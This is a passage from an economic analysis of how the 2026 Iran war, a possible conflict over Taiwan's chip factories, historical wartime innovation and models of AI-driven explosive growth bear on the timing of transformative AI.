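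TSMC would also be an obvious target for a preventive attack. Stratechery argues that if the United States alone had militarily decisive AI, China's best move would be to disable TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading.

### Taiwan's place by the 2050s

Twenty-five years is long enough for the chip industry to move. Japan lost its lead in chips in the 1990s and has struggled to regain it. Some industries are already becoming less exposed to a loss of Taiwan's chips. Bloomberg estimates that such a loss would cut German carmakers' output by up to 1.9 million vehicles in 2026 but by only about 1 million in 2030, because of new factories in the United States and Europe. If most AI chips came from several continents by 2050, a war over Taiwan would be a smaller problem for AI, though the industry could still depend on other single suppliers, above all ASML.

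As with lost output, though, a shortage would cause a longer delay if growth had slowed by the 2050s. If the stock of chips were growing by only 10% a year and a fifth of it wore out each year, most new chips would be replacements. Cutting the supply of new chips to a fifth of its normal level for 20 months would shrink the stock by 20% and set computing power back four years, compared with 20 months at today's growth rate.

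An earlier war would leave time to recover before the 2050s. If a war in 2030 cut supply to a fifth, the shortage would have to last more than a decade to delay transformative AI from 2040 to after 2050.

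## What did the 2026 war with Iran do to growth and to AI construction?

The war with Iran probably lowered world growth in 2026 by about half a percentage point, but there is little sign it slowed the building of chips and data centres. It cut off much of the Persian Gulf's oil, gas and helium for months at a time. AI companies and their suppliers could afford to pay more for the remaining supply, while many poorer buyers could not.

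### From February to December

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and on 8 March Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, passed $100 a barrel. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April and a preliminary deal in June. By 25 June oil was back at its pre-war price of just over $70, and American officials said traffic through the strait was nearing normal, according to Ramadan, Morgan and Zengerle's *Oil back to pre-war levels as Hormuz traffic rebounds* (2026).

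The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran struck several ships. President Trump ordered a new bombing campaign and halted it after two weeks (Al-Monitor's *Oil falls 9.5% in steepest drop in months*, 2026), but Iran kept attacking tankers. Brent reached $117.64 on 30 October, its highest close since April (EconoTimes' *December Brent Posts Highest Close Since April Amid Oman Tanker Attack*, 2026). It fell to about $95 by early December. AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026) puts Gulf oil exports in November at more than 80% of their pre-war level, though several more tankers struck mines at the start of December.

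### Five ways the war could have slowed AI

During the April ceasefire, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) traced how damage could spread through the AI supply chain if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months.

| Part of the industry | Threat | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
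| Data centres in the US | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Attacks, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil income, caution | High | Medium to high |

**Power for chip factories.** Like Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on shipped gas for electricity. The closure disrupted a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), and by April gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%. But TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was about $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue, while its operating profit was more than half of revenue. If electricity had become ten times as expensive, the bill would have taken almost 30% of revenue, and TSMC would still have kept more than 20% as profit. It could also have charged its customers more. In Epoch AI's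 example, Nvidia pays its suppliers $10,000 for a processor it sells for $40,000, so the tenfold rise would add at most about $2,700 to the cost of making it.

Rationing was a greater danger than price, because even a highly profitable factory cannot run without power. Epoch AI expected the governments of Taiwan and South Korea to cut off almost every other business before these factories, and Taiwan said a major gas producer had promised it supplies. The factories evidently kept running. In December the OECD named growing production and trade in AI goods as one reason the world economy had done better than expected, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026).

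**Gas prices and data centres.** An Nvidia H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and earns more than $15,000 in rent. Even if electricity tripled in price, the owner would still earn more by running it than by switching it off. Planned data centres are more vulnerable to higher costs. Epoch AI thought that a rise of 10 to 20% in total costs could stop some projects in Europe and Asia, especially those of smaller cloud companies with weak finances. American projects were safe from the gas shock because the country's export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not bid up the price of American gas.

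AI construction did not visibly slow worldwide. Fortune's total for the largest operators was at least $750 billion in the first half of 2026, a period that included four months of war. Some construction may still have shifted from Europe and Asia to the United States, which a worldwide total would not show. Epoch AI thought such a shift might make up for cancelled projects elsewhere. The strain on gas supplies will also outlast the fighting. An Iranian strike in March destroyed about 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity, or roughly 3% of the world's supply, and repairs may take three to five years.

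**Helium.** Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers, and the closure blocked Qatar's exports. Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers. One estimate puts the chip industry's share of helium use at 24%. If the world lost 30% of its helium and chipmakers still got all they need, other users would have about 40% less (30/76). Hospitals and laboratories would suffer from the shortage, but chip factories could keep running.

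Taiwan was vulnerable to this shock because it bought nearly 88% of its imported helium and similar gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). By July, however, the United States had become the leading supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). China kept its own helium at home, and Hsiao's *China's temporary helium export ban* (2026) reads this as a sign that Beijing expected a long shortage. The shortage did prove long. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) still put the loss at about 30% of world supply, and by then the American government had classed helium as a critical material (St. John's *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). In the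 spring, South Korea had reported enough reserves to last through June. The shortage lasted much longer, and the chip industry got through it by changing suppliers.

In the first weeks of the war, Iranian drones and missiles hit Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf. These were ordinary cloud sites, not AI ones, but Amazon's customers lost some services. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site being built for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates that is due to draw more than a gigawatt at first and eventually five. Epoch AI thought investors' fear of another war would do more harm than the strikes. It also doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, even without the war, because the region has about 2% of world output, few local workers, and higher energy costs than the United States.

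Investors still have reason to be afraid. Iran attacked Bahrain twice in three days in November, after a pause of some weeks (The Star's *Iran says path to US deal is open as oil falls*, 2026). But the attacks don't show how many projects companies have abandoned or moved, so this prediction is harder to judge than the one about helium.

**Money from the Gulf.** The sovereign wealth funds of four Gulf states together hold more than $5 trillion, and Gulf investors have reportedly put or promised about $300 billion into AI. Epoch AI considered this funding the most exposed channel because it comes from oil. It also noted that the funding amounts to tens of billions of dollars a year, while the world may soon spend over a trillion a year on AI. If $50 billion of that trillion disappeared and computing power fell 5% short as a result, AI would be about three weeks behind at the recent growth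 rate of 2.5-fold a year.

Higher prices have since made up for much of the lost trade. In November, the Gulf as a whole sold 80% of its pre-war volume at $95 a barrel instead of about $72, which brought in about 106% of its pre-war oil income (0.8 × 95/72). This does not restore the income lost in the spring and summer, and producers without a pipeline around the strait did worse than Saudi Arabia. Gulf governments also have to repair refineries and ports, and those repairs will compete with AI for money.

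### What happened to world growth

The IMF revised its forecast for 2026 several times as the war went on.

| Forecast | World growth in 2026 | Assumption about the war |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3% | None |
| April, if there had been no war | 3.4% | None |
| April, main forecast | 3.1% | Disruption fades by mid-2026 |
| April, adverse scenario | 2.5% | Energy prices rise more and for longer |
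| April, severe scenario | About 2% | More damage to oil and gas facilities |
| July | 3.0% | Strait reopens in July, trade normal by March 2027 |
| October | 3.1% | Oil and gas shipments resume by March 2027 |

The January figure is from The Express Tribune's *IMF forecasts 2026 global GDP growth at 3.3%*, and the April figures are from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The July and October figures are from the Associated Press articles *IMF sees world economy growing just 3% this year amid Iran war* (2026) and *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), respectively. The IMF now puts growth in 2025 at 3.5%, so growth slowed by 0.4 percentage points in 2026. The OECD is slightly more optimistic and in December raised its 2026 forecast from 2.9% to 3.2%.

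The IMF's April forecasts, 3.4% growth without the war and 3.1% with it, are a better measure of the war's effect on growth than the 0.4-point slowdown, because growth might not have stayed at 3.5% in peacetime. But the 3.1% forecast assumed a short war. The war lasted longer and growth was still about 3.1%, so something else must have gone better than expected.

The IMF credits AI investment with supporting growth. Petya Koeva Brooks, deputy head of its research department, told reporters in July that the strength of this investment had surprised the fund since April (Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF*, 2026). Between July and October the IMF raised its growth forecast, even though it also raised its estimate of the year's increase in oil prices from 32% to 41%. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) attributes the higher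 forecast largely to spending on AI infrastructure.

The war still held back growth. The AI boom would presumably have raised growth in peacetime too, so the war's effect has to be measured against a path that includes the boom. Inflation forecasts allow a rough estimate. In April the IMF expected world prices to rise by 4.4% in its main forecast and 5.4% in its adverse scenario. By October it expected 4.7%, about a third of the way between them. If the war also moved growth a third of the way from the main forecast of 3.1% to the adverse 2.5%, it would by itself have cut growth to 2.9%, half a point below the peacetime figure of 3.4%. AI and other good news would then have added back 0.2 points.

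At 3% annual growth, a loss of half a percent sets the world economy back by about two months. The size of the loss is uncertain because subsidies held some prices down and AI demand pushed others up. It could easily be 0.3 points, or 0.9 points if the adverse scenario was closer to the truth.

There is no clear sign that the war caused a lasting loss of output. The IMF expects growth of 3.4% in 2027, compared with the 3.2% it forecast before the war. Output in 2027 would then be 6.6% above its 2025 level (1.031 × 1.034), the same increase as in the January forecast (1.033 × 1.032). Without the war, output would probably have been higher still. The forecast also depends on ships returning to the strait by March, which the mines of early December make less certain.

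AI investment was one of several things that softened the war's effect on growth. Countries also drew on their oil stocks, producers outside the Gulf pumped more, China cut its crude imports, and governments helped households with their bills. The OECD warns that these buffers are "wearing thin", because energy stocks are low, households have spent savings, and governments have borrowed more. A second year like 2026 would therefore do more damage.

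The boost from AI could also fade. So far it has come mostly from building data centres and making the equipment for them, and much less from AI doing people's work. According to the OECD, fewer than one person in ten uses AI intensively every day. If investors lost confidence in AI's profits, the spending that supported growth in 2026 would fall while the other buffers were low.

### Who gained and who lost

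In its October forecast the IMF expected rich countries to grow by 2.1% in 2026, slightly faster than in 2025. It expected growth in emerging and developing countries to slow from 4.5% to 3.7%, and the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia to shrink. The forecast for the United States, which exports energy and builds AI, stayed at 2.3%. Forecasts rose for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, which supply AI hardware. Thirty-two countries accounted for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in April. Poor countries that import their fuel and make nothing for data centres bore the full shock of the war without benefiting from the AI boom.

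As with climate damage, most of the loss fell on countries that contribute little money or equipment to AI. This helps explain how the war could take half a percent off world output without obviously delaying AI. A small delay could still have escaped notice. If the war had reduced AI construction by 5%, nobody could tell from the totals, because even the IMF's economists had not foreseen how much companies would spend.

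### Why a war over chips would be different

AI construction continued through 2026 because its suppliers could outbid other industries for scarce goods. That works only if other buyers use enough of a good to absorb the shortage. They could absorb the whole loss of helium, but AI already takes more than 90% of advanced packaging. If 30% of packaging capacity disappeared, other users could give up at most 10 percentage points, so AI would lose at least 20 of its 90 points, or 22% of its supply. If Taiwan's factories were lost, AI companies would mostly be bidding against each other.

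The fighting in 2026 also stayed thousands of kilometres from the chip factories, and the United States and China went on trading. By Bloomberg's estimate, a war between those two would cost the world almost 20 times as much in its first year. Other producers of oil and helium could sell more within months, but new chip factories take years to build. The war with Iran is good evidence that AI can survive expensive energy and disrupted shipping, so it should make forecasters less worried about similar regional wars, but not about a war over Taiwan.

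## When have wars and disasters sped up invention and automation?

Wars have sped up invention in fields where a government paid for research and the enemy could not reach the laboratories. Worker shortages caused by war or floods have sped up the adoption of machines that had already been invented. But wars have also cut scientists off from one another and lowered manufacturing productivity. A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would probably delay AI on balance, because a crash programme to speed up AI would need the missing chips.

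### American research in the Second World War

Before 1940, the American government paid for little research outside farming. In June 1940, Vannevar Bush, a former dean of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, persuaded President Roosevelt to fund military research at universities and companies. Bush's agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), had signed more than 2,200 contracts by 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the peak, the government paid for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, over five times the prewar share.

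In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) grouped American patents into clusters by county and field of technology, and compared clusters that did more OSRD work with those that did less. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970, the clusters with the most OSRD work were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than those with none. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, produced ten times as many electronics patents in 1960 as before the war.

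New companies started up or moved in where skilled people had already gathered, and high-tech employment also grew there. The gains did not come mainly from follow-ups to the wartime inventions, or from the firms and inventors who had done the war work. Later government funding helped but wasn't essential.

This is strong evidence that wartime funding changed where Americans did research and what they worked on. It is weaker evidence that the country as a whole invented more, because engineers who moved to Massachusetts were no longer inventing elsewhere. Gross and Sampat find that American patenting in OSRD's fields rose relative to foreign patenting after the war. That suggests a national gain, but wartime damage to laboratories in Germany and Japan would also have widened the gap.

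More recent data also suggest that defence research attracts private money instead of driving it out. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) studied industries in OECD countries and firms in France. Because governments may favour industries that are already thriving, it relied on changes in defence research, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's prospects. It found that 10% more government-funded research led to 5 to 6% more private research in the same industry or firm, and that productivity rose as a result. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, so some of the benefit may go to rivals.

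### Learning in aircraft plants

War can also force factories to become more efficient. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) uses archival records of American aircraft production in the Second World War. As strategy changed, the armed forces switched their orders between types of aircraft, so a plant could receive more orders for reasons unrelated to how well it was run. Productivity rose when orders did, mostly in plants that were already close to full capacity. These plants improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. An early draft (Ilzetzki, 2021) estimated that productivity rose 0.2% for each 1% rise in demand, so doubling a plant's orders would raise its productivity by about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

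American manufacturing as a whole did much worse. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) compared 1941 with 1948, because prices and output in the years between are hard to measure. Barely 5% of wartime military spending had taken place by December 1941. Field calculated total factor productivity (TFP) by growth accounting, with weights of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on labour.

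TFP in manufacturing rose by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948. If the earlier trend had continued, TFP would have been 24% higher in 1948 than in 1941. Instead it was 9% lower, which put it 27% below the trend.

Field's result depends partly on his measure of capital, which grew by 6.75% a year because it includes factories that the government built. If many of these were useless in peacetime, and useful capital grew by only 2% a year, TFP would have been flat (−1.40 + 0.3 × 4.75 = 0.03), which is still far below the prewar trend. The economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical of Field's conclusion, but the evidence makes it hard to argue that the war gave manufacturing as a whole a lasting boost.

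Ilzetzki and Field can both be right. Suppose a plant learns to build B-24 bombers more cheaply every month, then switches to the larger B-29, which cost about three times as much. Productivity rises while the plant makes each model, but it rises overall only if a B-29 is worth enough B-24s. Shortages, hoarding and stoppages also held back other factories during the war. Afterward, the United States stopped making most war goods, so much of what workers had learned lost its value. Field (2023) estimates in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that total factor productivity fell by 5.1% a year up to 1945, which implies that it recovered by about 3.5% a year over the next three years.

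Knowledge about AI gained in a war would probably keep more of its value afterward than skill at assembling bombers did. A better way to train a model for the army could also improve models for hospitals or offices, much as radar research contributed to civilian electronics. Skill at assembling one type of drone, however, might be worth as little after a war as skill at assembling bombers was.

### The collapse of international science in 1914

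When the First World War began, scientists in Britain, France and the other Allied countries lost contact with scientists in Germany, who had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Journals arrived late and international conferences stopped. Allied scientists boycotted their German colleagues for years after the fighting ended.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the effects using 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to domestic research. Citations to the enemy's prewar research did not fall in the same way. Scientists had probably not seen the new work, since anyone refusing to cite the enemy on principle would have stopped citing the older papers too.

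Iaria and colleagues tested whether this harmed research by comparing scientists who had relied on the other side's best work, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on work from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to the other side's best work also made fewer discoveries that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The most productive scientists lost the most. The results held when the researchers left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on poison gas. Scientists in the affected fields had also not died at higher rates than others.

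The 30% is a difference between two groups, so it leaves out any effect the war had on both. A war on a country's own territory also does direct damage. *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger) reports that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion, that 22% of top universities suffered physical destruction, and that collaboration with Russian scientists fell by more than 40%.

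A war between the United States and China could split AI research along similar lines. The internet would make the split harder to enforce than it was in 1914, and the leading American companies already keep much of their research secret. Losing foreign knowledge would therefore probably slow AI less than it slowed biochemistry, and much less than losing chips would.

### Missing workers and threshing machines

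When an army takes many workers, those who remain cost more to hire, so machines that replace them become a better investment. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022) tested this on Britain's wars with France between 1793 and 1815. At their peak, the British armed forces included 10 to 14% of adult men. Threshing, or beating grain loose from the stalk, took up about half of all farm labour in winter, and a machine could do in two months what had taken a farm's workers ten months.

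Voth and colleagues traced recruits to their home districts through army and navy records. They found 4,875 machines in government surveys and newspaper advertisements for farm sales, which often listed the equipment. They divided England and Wales into 2,600 cells of equal size. Where recruitment was one standard deviation higher, the number of labour-saving machines was about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and somewhat less after allowing for other local differences.

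Recruiters might have favoured places where farming was unusual, so Voth and colleagues also used differences in recruitment that were unrelated to farming. Navy captains took many of their sailors by force, and large warships could anchor only in water about 15 metres deep. Among districts near the coast, those closest to such water lost more men. Army recruitment was no higher there, and the smaller merchant ships mostly used other ports. The estimated effect grows to between 0.57 and 0.92 standard deviations when they use only these differences. They found no clear effect on turnip cutters and other machines that did not save labour, which supports the explanation that labour scarcity drove adoption.

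The gap between 0.2 and 0.92 is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect. Voth and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to incomplete records, since only about 30% of the sailors' entries include a usable birthplace. In the latest version (2026), they write more carefully that the evidence "suggests" a causal link.

The Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle had already invented the threshing machine in the late 18th century, but the war made more farmers buy one, especially where trained mechanics could maintain it and banks could lend the money. Invention followed later. From the 1840s onwards, counties that had adopted more threshing machines entered more productive designs at agricultural competitions, presumably because local mechanics had more practice with the machines.

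A flood can create the same kind of shortage. In 1927 the Mississippi flooded large parts of the American South, and many Black workers left the flooded counties for good. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) compared these counties with similar ones nearby that had stayed dry. Over time, landowners in the flooded counties modernised their farms and used more capital. The loss of cheap labour probably drove them to use machines, since they had tried to stop the workers from leaving.

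### When the missing workers are inventors

Wartime deaths have increased invention in some places and reduced it in others. Bergeaud, Chaniot and Malgouyres (2025), in *Escaping Labor Scarcity*, find that deaths of young men in the First World War raised patenting in the better-educated parts of France, mainly for labour-saving technology. This added about 6,000 patents over 15 years, roughly the number produced in one normal year. In Britain, according to *Human Capital Shocks and Innovation*, parishes that lost 10% more men became slightly less likely to produce any patent, and the fall was three times as large for breakthrough patents. The dead included future inventors and people who would have worked with them, and the harm was greatest in complex fields.

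The effect also differs between sectors. Franck's *Labor scarcity, technology adoption and innovation* found that cholera deaths in 19th-century France sped up the adoption of technology on farms but slowed it in industry, at least in the short run.

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) found that military deaths in the Second World War equal to 1% of a country's population were associated with about 10% higher output per person in 1985, while civilian deaths were associated with lower output. Military deaths left a shortage of young workers in particular, which the researchers think encouraged firms to automate. But the study compared only 31 countries, and the estimate halves in a subset of 18. The result may partly reflect countries such as West Germany and Japan, which grew rapidly for many other reasons.

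AI depends on a small number of highly skilled researchers and chip engineers. A war might speed up the use of AI if it drafted office workers and drivers, but it would slow AI's development if it killed or scattered TSMC's engineers.

### Does heat lead firms to buy robots?

Heat makes workers less productive, so it could encourage automation in the same way as a shortage of labour. Economists have studied its effect on workers far more than its effect on purchases of robots, but the size of the incentive is easy to estimate. In the Indian factory data described earlier, each extra degree lowers annual output by about 2%. If wages don't change, the labour needed for each product costs about 2% more. Suppose the cost of a robot is falling by 5% a year compared with wages. One degree of warming would then make the robot cheaper than a worker about five months sooner (0.02/0.05 = 0.4 years).

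Even this may overstate how much heat speeds up automation. A factory can install air conditioning instead of robots, and a firm that earns less in hot years has less money to spend on robots. The outdoor jobs that cooling can't protect are among the hardest to automate. A very hot region might automate a little sooner because of warming, but cheaper and more capable robots would matter much more.

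### What the successful cases had in common

The wartime projects that sped up technology most had safe factories, government money, and an invention that was nearly ready. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, and several countries were developing radar before the war. Contracts from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid for the expensive work of making such ideas useful, in laboratories and factories that enemy bombers could not reach.

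The way the government paid for research mattered too. Gross and Sampat note that the First World War had pulled scientists out of their laboratories, whereas OSRD mostly paid universities and companies to do the research. Government buyers also affect what people invent. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, found that patents for artificial limbs rose substantially in the American Civil War and the First World War. Inventors concentrated on production methods in the Civil War but not in the First World War, and in each war they improved the qualities that that war's buyers wanted.

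America's loss of natural rubber in the Second World War is the closest historical parallel to a loss of Taiwan's chips. In early 1942 Japan conquered the plantations that had supplied about 90% of that rubber. The American government paid for dozens of new factories, and output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Chemists had already worked out the main processes in the 1930s, and the United States had the oil, steel and engineers to use them. The programme replaced the lost supply within three years, but tyres were rationed in the meantime, and the country had no more rubber during those years than it would have had in peacetime.

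### Could a crash programme make up for lost chips?

America's AI laboratories and existing data centres would probably survive a war over Taiwan, but the factories that make most of their chips might not. Engineers know how to replace those factories, as they did with rubber, but doing so would probably take three to five years, longer than the rubber programme took.

Faster progress in algorithms could make up part of the loss. Algorithms would have to improve about 80% faster than in peacetime throughout a 20-month shortage to cancel the eight-month delay estimated earlier. If they improved 50% faster, AI would still be about three months behind. To cancel the delay from a five-year shortage, they would have to improve about 85% faster for all five years.

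There is some reason to expect faster progress. Voth and colleagues cite Hanlon's finding that when the American Civil War cut off Britain's usual cotton, British inventors introduced more machines suited to cotton from elsewhere. AI researchers short of chips would likewise look for ways to use fewer or older chips. But they also need chips to test their ideas, so an 80% increase is hard to believe.

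Mobilisation would leave many jobs unfilled, and AI could take over some of them quickly because the software already exists. But in a chip shortage, employers would have to compete with each other and the armed forces for a nearly fixed amount of computing power, whereas farmers short of labour in 1810 could order another threshing machine. In 1944 munitions made up about 40% of American manufacturing. If the military took the same share of the country's computing power, the amount left for everyone else would be set back by about seven months at the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, although some military work would also benefit civilian AI.

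### What military spending on AI suggests

Government money would probably speed up AI less than it sped up radar, because AI already has so much private money. OSRD spent about $10 billion in today's prices during the whole war. The largest data-centre operators committed roughly 70 times as much in the first half of 2026. This comparison mixes research with construction, and it leaves out most of the atomic bomb project, which cost several times as much as OSRD. Even so, AI is probably much less short of money than radar or penicillin was in 1940.

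The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other vehicles, in its budget for fiscal year 2026. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together these sums are about 1% of what the largest operators are committing in a year. The American military is therefore mainly a customer for AI that companies developed with private money, whereas in the 1940s it was the main sponsor of radar.

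We can't use the estimate by Moretti and colleagues to predict how much a rise in military spending would speed up AI. Applied without adjustment, it implies that a 10% increase in these Pentagon sums, or $1.4 billion, would raise private spending by at least 5%, or some $75 billion a year. That isn't believable, because the Pentagon pays for such a small part of the total.

Public money would matter much more if a war frightened off private investors. A government at war could afford to replace their investment, since the $265 billion TSMC plans to invest in the United States in total is less than a third of the annual American military budget. Most of the government's money would go to rebuilding what the war had destroyed.

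Military rivalry is more likely to speed up AI if it stops short of war. During the Cold War, the share of American patents funded by the government was more than half what it had been at the peak of the Second World War, while factories stayed safe and trade with allies continued. A decade of tension over Taiwan without a blockade could similarly bring more public money and urgency to AI while chips kept arriving, but it would also raise the risk of a war that would stop chip shipments.

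## Would the same shocks matter less if AI made growth fast?

Fast growth would shorten the delay caused by most wars and nearly all climate damage. It would give much less protection against a loss of chips or power, because AI-driven growth would depend on them.

### Machines that build machines

Today most machines need people to run them. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, many of the new machines add little. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from the simplest case in which machines can replace people completely:

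Y = A × K + B × L

K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. A is no longer TFP, but the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. B is what one worker produces. L grows slowly, but people can use part of each year's output to build more machines, which then produce more output. Once machines do nearly all the work, the second term hardly matters and

growth = s × A − δ

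where s is the share of output that people invest and δ the share of machines that wears out each year. If each machine can build one new machine a year, people invest 35% of output, and 5% of machines wear out, the economy grows by 0.35 × 1 − 0.05, or 30% a year. It does so without any new inventions. If better technology also raises A, growth speeds up every year.

Land and other resources in fixed supply would slow this down. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these resources at no more than about 5%. With a 5% share, output in their model grows 20 times (1/0.05) as fast as technology improves, so a 1% annual improvement in technology would produce 20% annual growth. Today, output would grow about 1.5 times as fast as technology improves if the population were constant.

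*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000 if AI can match the efficiency of the human brain. At that price, growth would pass 30% a year if people invested about 20% of output, a normal share for a rich country. The paper puts the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Its definition requires output to rise 30% above its highest earlier level within a year, so recovery after a war doesn't count.

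AI could also do research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation in which fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere makes growth explode within six years. This happens partly because higher output pays for more research, which raises output further, so a shock that lowered output would also weaken this feedback loop.

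### The tasks that stay slow

The main objection is that production needs many different tasks, and being extremely good at some of them doesn't make up for being slow at the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks weak links. Suppose AI did some tasks without limit and at no cost, and those tasks now account for a share c of GDP. Output would rise by a factor of

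(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means not very easily. Cognitive work that people could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, so automating all of it perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth. The result is sensitive to σ. At 0.75, the same automation would more than triple output.

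Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with AI gradually automating both production and research. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes shortly before 2060. Even then, if people must always do a few percent of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the slow pace at which people improve.

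Both of Jones and Tonetti's simulations depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated since 1950. The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy is already well behind it. But both simulations could also be too slow, because they rely on how fast machines improved in the past, and AI may improve faster. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

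Jones and Tonetti agree with Trammell and Korinek that growth explodes once machines can do every task, but they disagree with the optimists, mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the dispute to weak links, the tasks that limit output until they are automated. Because of this disagreement, forecasts vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios that range from an extra 0.12% of growth a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to total growth of 30% a year or more.

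### How long the same loss would last

The table applies the delay formula to growth rates from across this range, assuming that the shock lowers output once and does not change later growth.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Delay from a 5% loss | From a 10% loss | From a 30% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Economists' median forecast for the US in the late 2040s | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 14.4 years |
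| 3.5% | The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 10.4 years |
| 10% | Jones and Tonetti's fast case in 2040 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 30% | Explosive growth | 0.2 years | 0.4 years | 1.4 years |

If growth reached 30% a year, the 4% loss of output that warming will probably cause by 2050 would set the economy back by about two months. Even a war that destroyed 30% of world output would set it back by less than a year and a half.

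People may not lose less just because the delay is shorter. If the world economy were ten times as large as today's, losing a tenth of its output would mean losing as much as the whole world produces now. Many people who die or lose their homes in a war will also get nothing from the recovery, however fast it is.

### When the shock hits growth itself

In the neoclassical model, losing a tenth of all capital lowers output by about 3.4%, and growth then speeds up until the economy has made up the loss. In the machine economy above, losing a tenth of the machines lowers output by 10%, and growth doesn't speed up afterwards. Output still returns to its earlier level in about five months, but only because the economy was already growing so fast.

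The economy would do much worse if the shock reduced A or s. Suppose a war made chips and energy scarce, so that each machine built only 0.9 new machines a year. Output would fall by 10% at once, and growth would drop from 30% to 26.5%. After ten years, output would be 32% below its old path. If fear of another war halved investment instead, growth would fall from 30% to 12.5%. When an economy grows by reinvesting its output, damage that would otherwise only lower output can also slow its growth.

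Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold gives a similar result for the price of chips. If a shortage doubled the cost of an AI worker to $30,000, people would have to invest about 32% of output instead of 20% to keep growth above 30%, even as the war made them poorer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect growth after full automation to approach the historical growth rate of computing power, 20 to 30% a year, but they assume there will be enough energy and other hardware to keep the computers running, which a war could prevent.

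Weak links make a shortage worse too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns that damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. The warning is mainly about people misusing AI, but the paper's examples of weak links also include ASML's chipmaking machines and supply chains during the pandemic. With σ at 0.3, losing half of an input lowers output by about 8% if the input accounts for 5% of costs, and by about 22% if it accounts for 20%. Computing power could reach the larger share once AI does most work, so losing half of it might hurt the economy of the 2050s far more than it would today. The loss would be smaller if people could take back some of the work, but after a decade of automation many would be out of practice.

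### Countries that growth leaves behind

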